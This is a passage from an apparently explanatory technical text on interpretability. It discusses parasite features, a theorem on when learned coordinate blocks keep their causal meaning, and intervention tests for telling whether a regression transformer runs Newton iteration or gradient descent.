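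A rule against unnatural states would not reliably exclude parasites. Other inputs may activate the output direction in normal use, so a swap can leave the network in a state that occurs naturally, though not for that input. *Parasite Features* proposes checking each apparent pathway separately. This requires judgement, because the paper gives no general definition of when two directions operate independently in a network.

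### Blocks that keep their meaning

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider a valid abstraction in which each concept corresponds to a separate block of coordinates. They prove that the abstraction stays valid if one applies any invertible function within a block and then moves coordinates to new positions, as long as one keeps track of which block each coordinate belongs to. These are the only changes that preserve every abstraction built on the blocks.

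Mixing two blocks can turn a simple overwrite into an operation that depends on the state of another block. Let x₁ and x₂ be binary variables, each forming its own block, and replace x₁ with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now requires copying the current value of x₂ into y₁. The circuit for the equality task has this problem because recovering the missing comparison requires combining its two internal variables.

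Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the result with autoencoders, networks that encode data and then reconstruct it. They trained a reference autoencoder and, independently, ten others, keeping the four of those ten that reconstructed the data accurately enough. They then edited a concept in the reference network and transferred the edit to the other four, block by block. The edited outputs had a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstructions, so the edits kept nearly all their intended meaning.

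This criterion permits complicated functions within a block, so it does not assume that encodings are linear. However, the theorem takes the blocks and their meanings as given, and the experiment used labelled concepts to match the blocks. If someone treats a parasite as a valid block, the theorem guarantees that a change of coordinates will preserve it.

### Applying the restrictions to regression solvers

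For a regression transformer, testing on new prompts can't distinguish Newton iteration from gradient descent at the equivalent number of steps, so requiring a map to generalise helps only if it must generalise to new interventions. An experimenter could fit the map using one kind of swap, then check whether it predicts the result of another, such as replacing the answers halfway through the computation.

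A complexity penalty risks predetermining which algorithm is chosen, whatever the network shows. For example, a penalty on each stored number would favour gradient descent from the start, because a weight vector is much smaller than Newton's matrix M.

Allowing only linear maps could distinguish the hand-built versions of the two solvers. At the position of the j-th example, the gradient descent version stores x_j and a residual, while the Newton iteration version stores Mx_j. Since M depends on all the x vectors in the prompt, no fixed linear map can turn the first into the second for every prompt, though a RevNet over the whole layer might. In trained transformers, however, Akyürek and colleagues recovered the stored quantities better with non-linear probes than with linear ones, so a linear test might wrongly reject both solvers.

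Under the condition on blocks, finding 2M, or M in rotated coordinates, counts as finding M, because one can convert between these forms within the block. The weight vector w = Mb is a different variable because computing it also requires the answers.

Restrictions on pathways are the most promising because the two solvers' later steps use different quantities. If two prompts have the same x vectors but different answers, swapping the part that holds M should not affect the prediction, while swapping a weight vector should change it. A network that runs gradient descent could still pass the check for M if a flexible map computed M from the x vectors that the network keeps. The experimenter should therefore also swap the supposed M between prompts with different x vectors, and then remove it. If removing it leaves the predictions intact, as with the supposed carry in Llama, the network probably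 doesn't use it to solve the regression.
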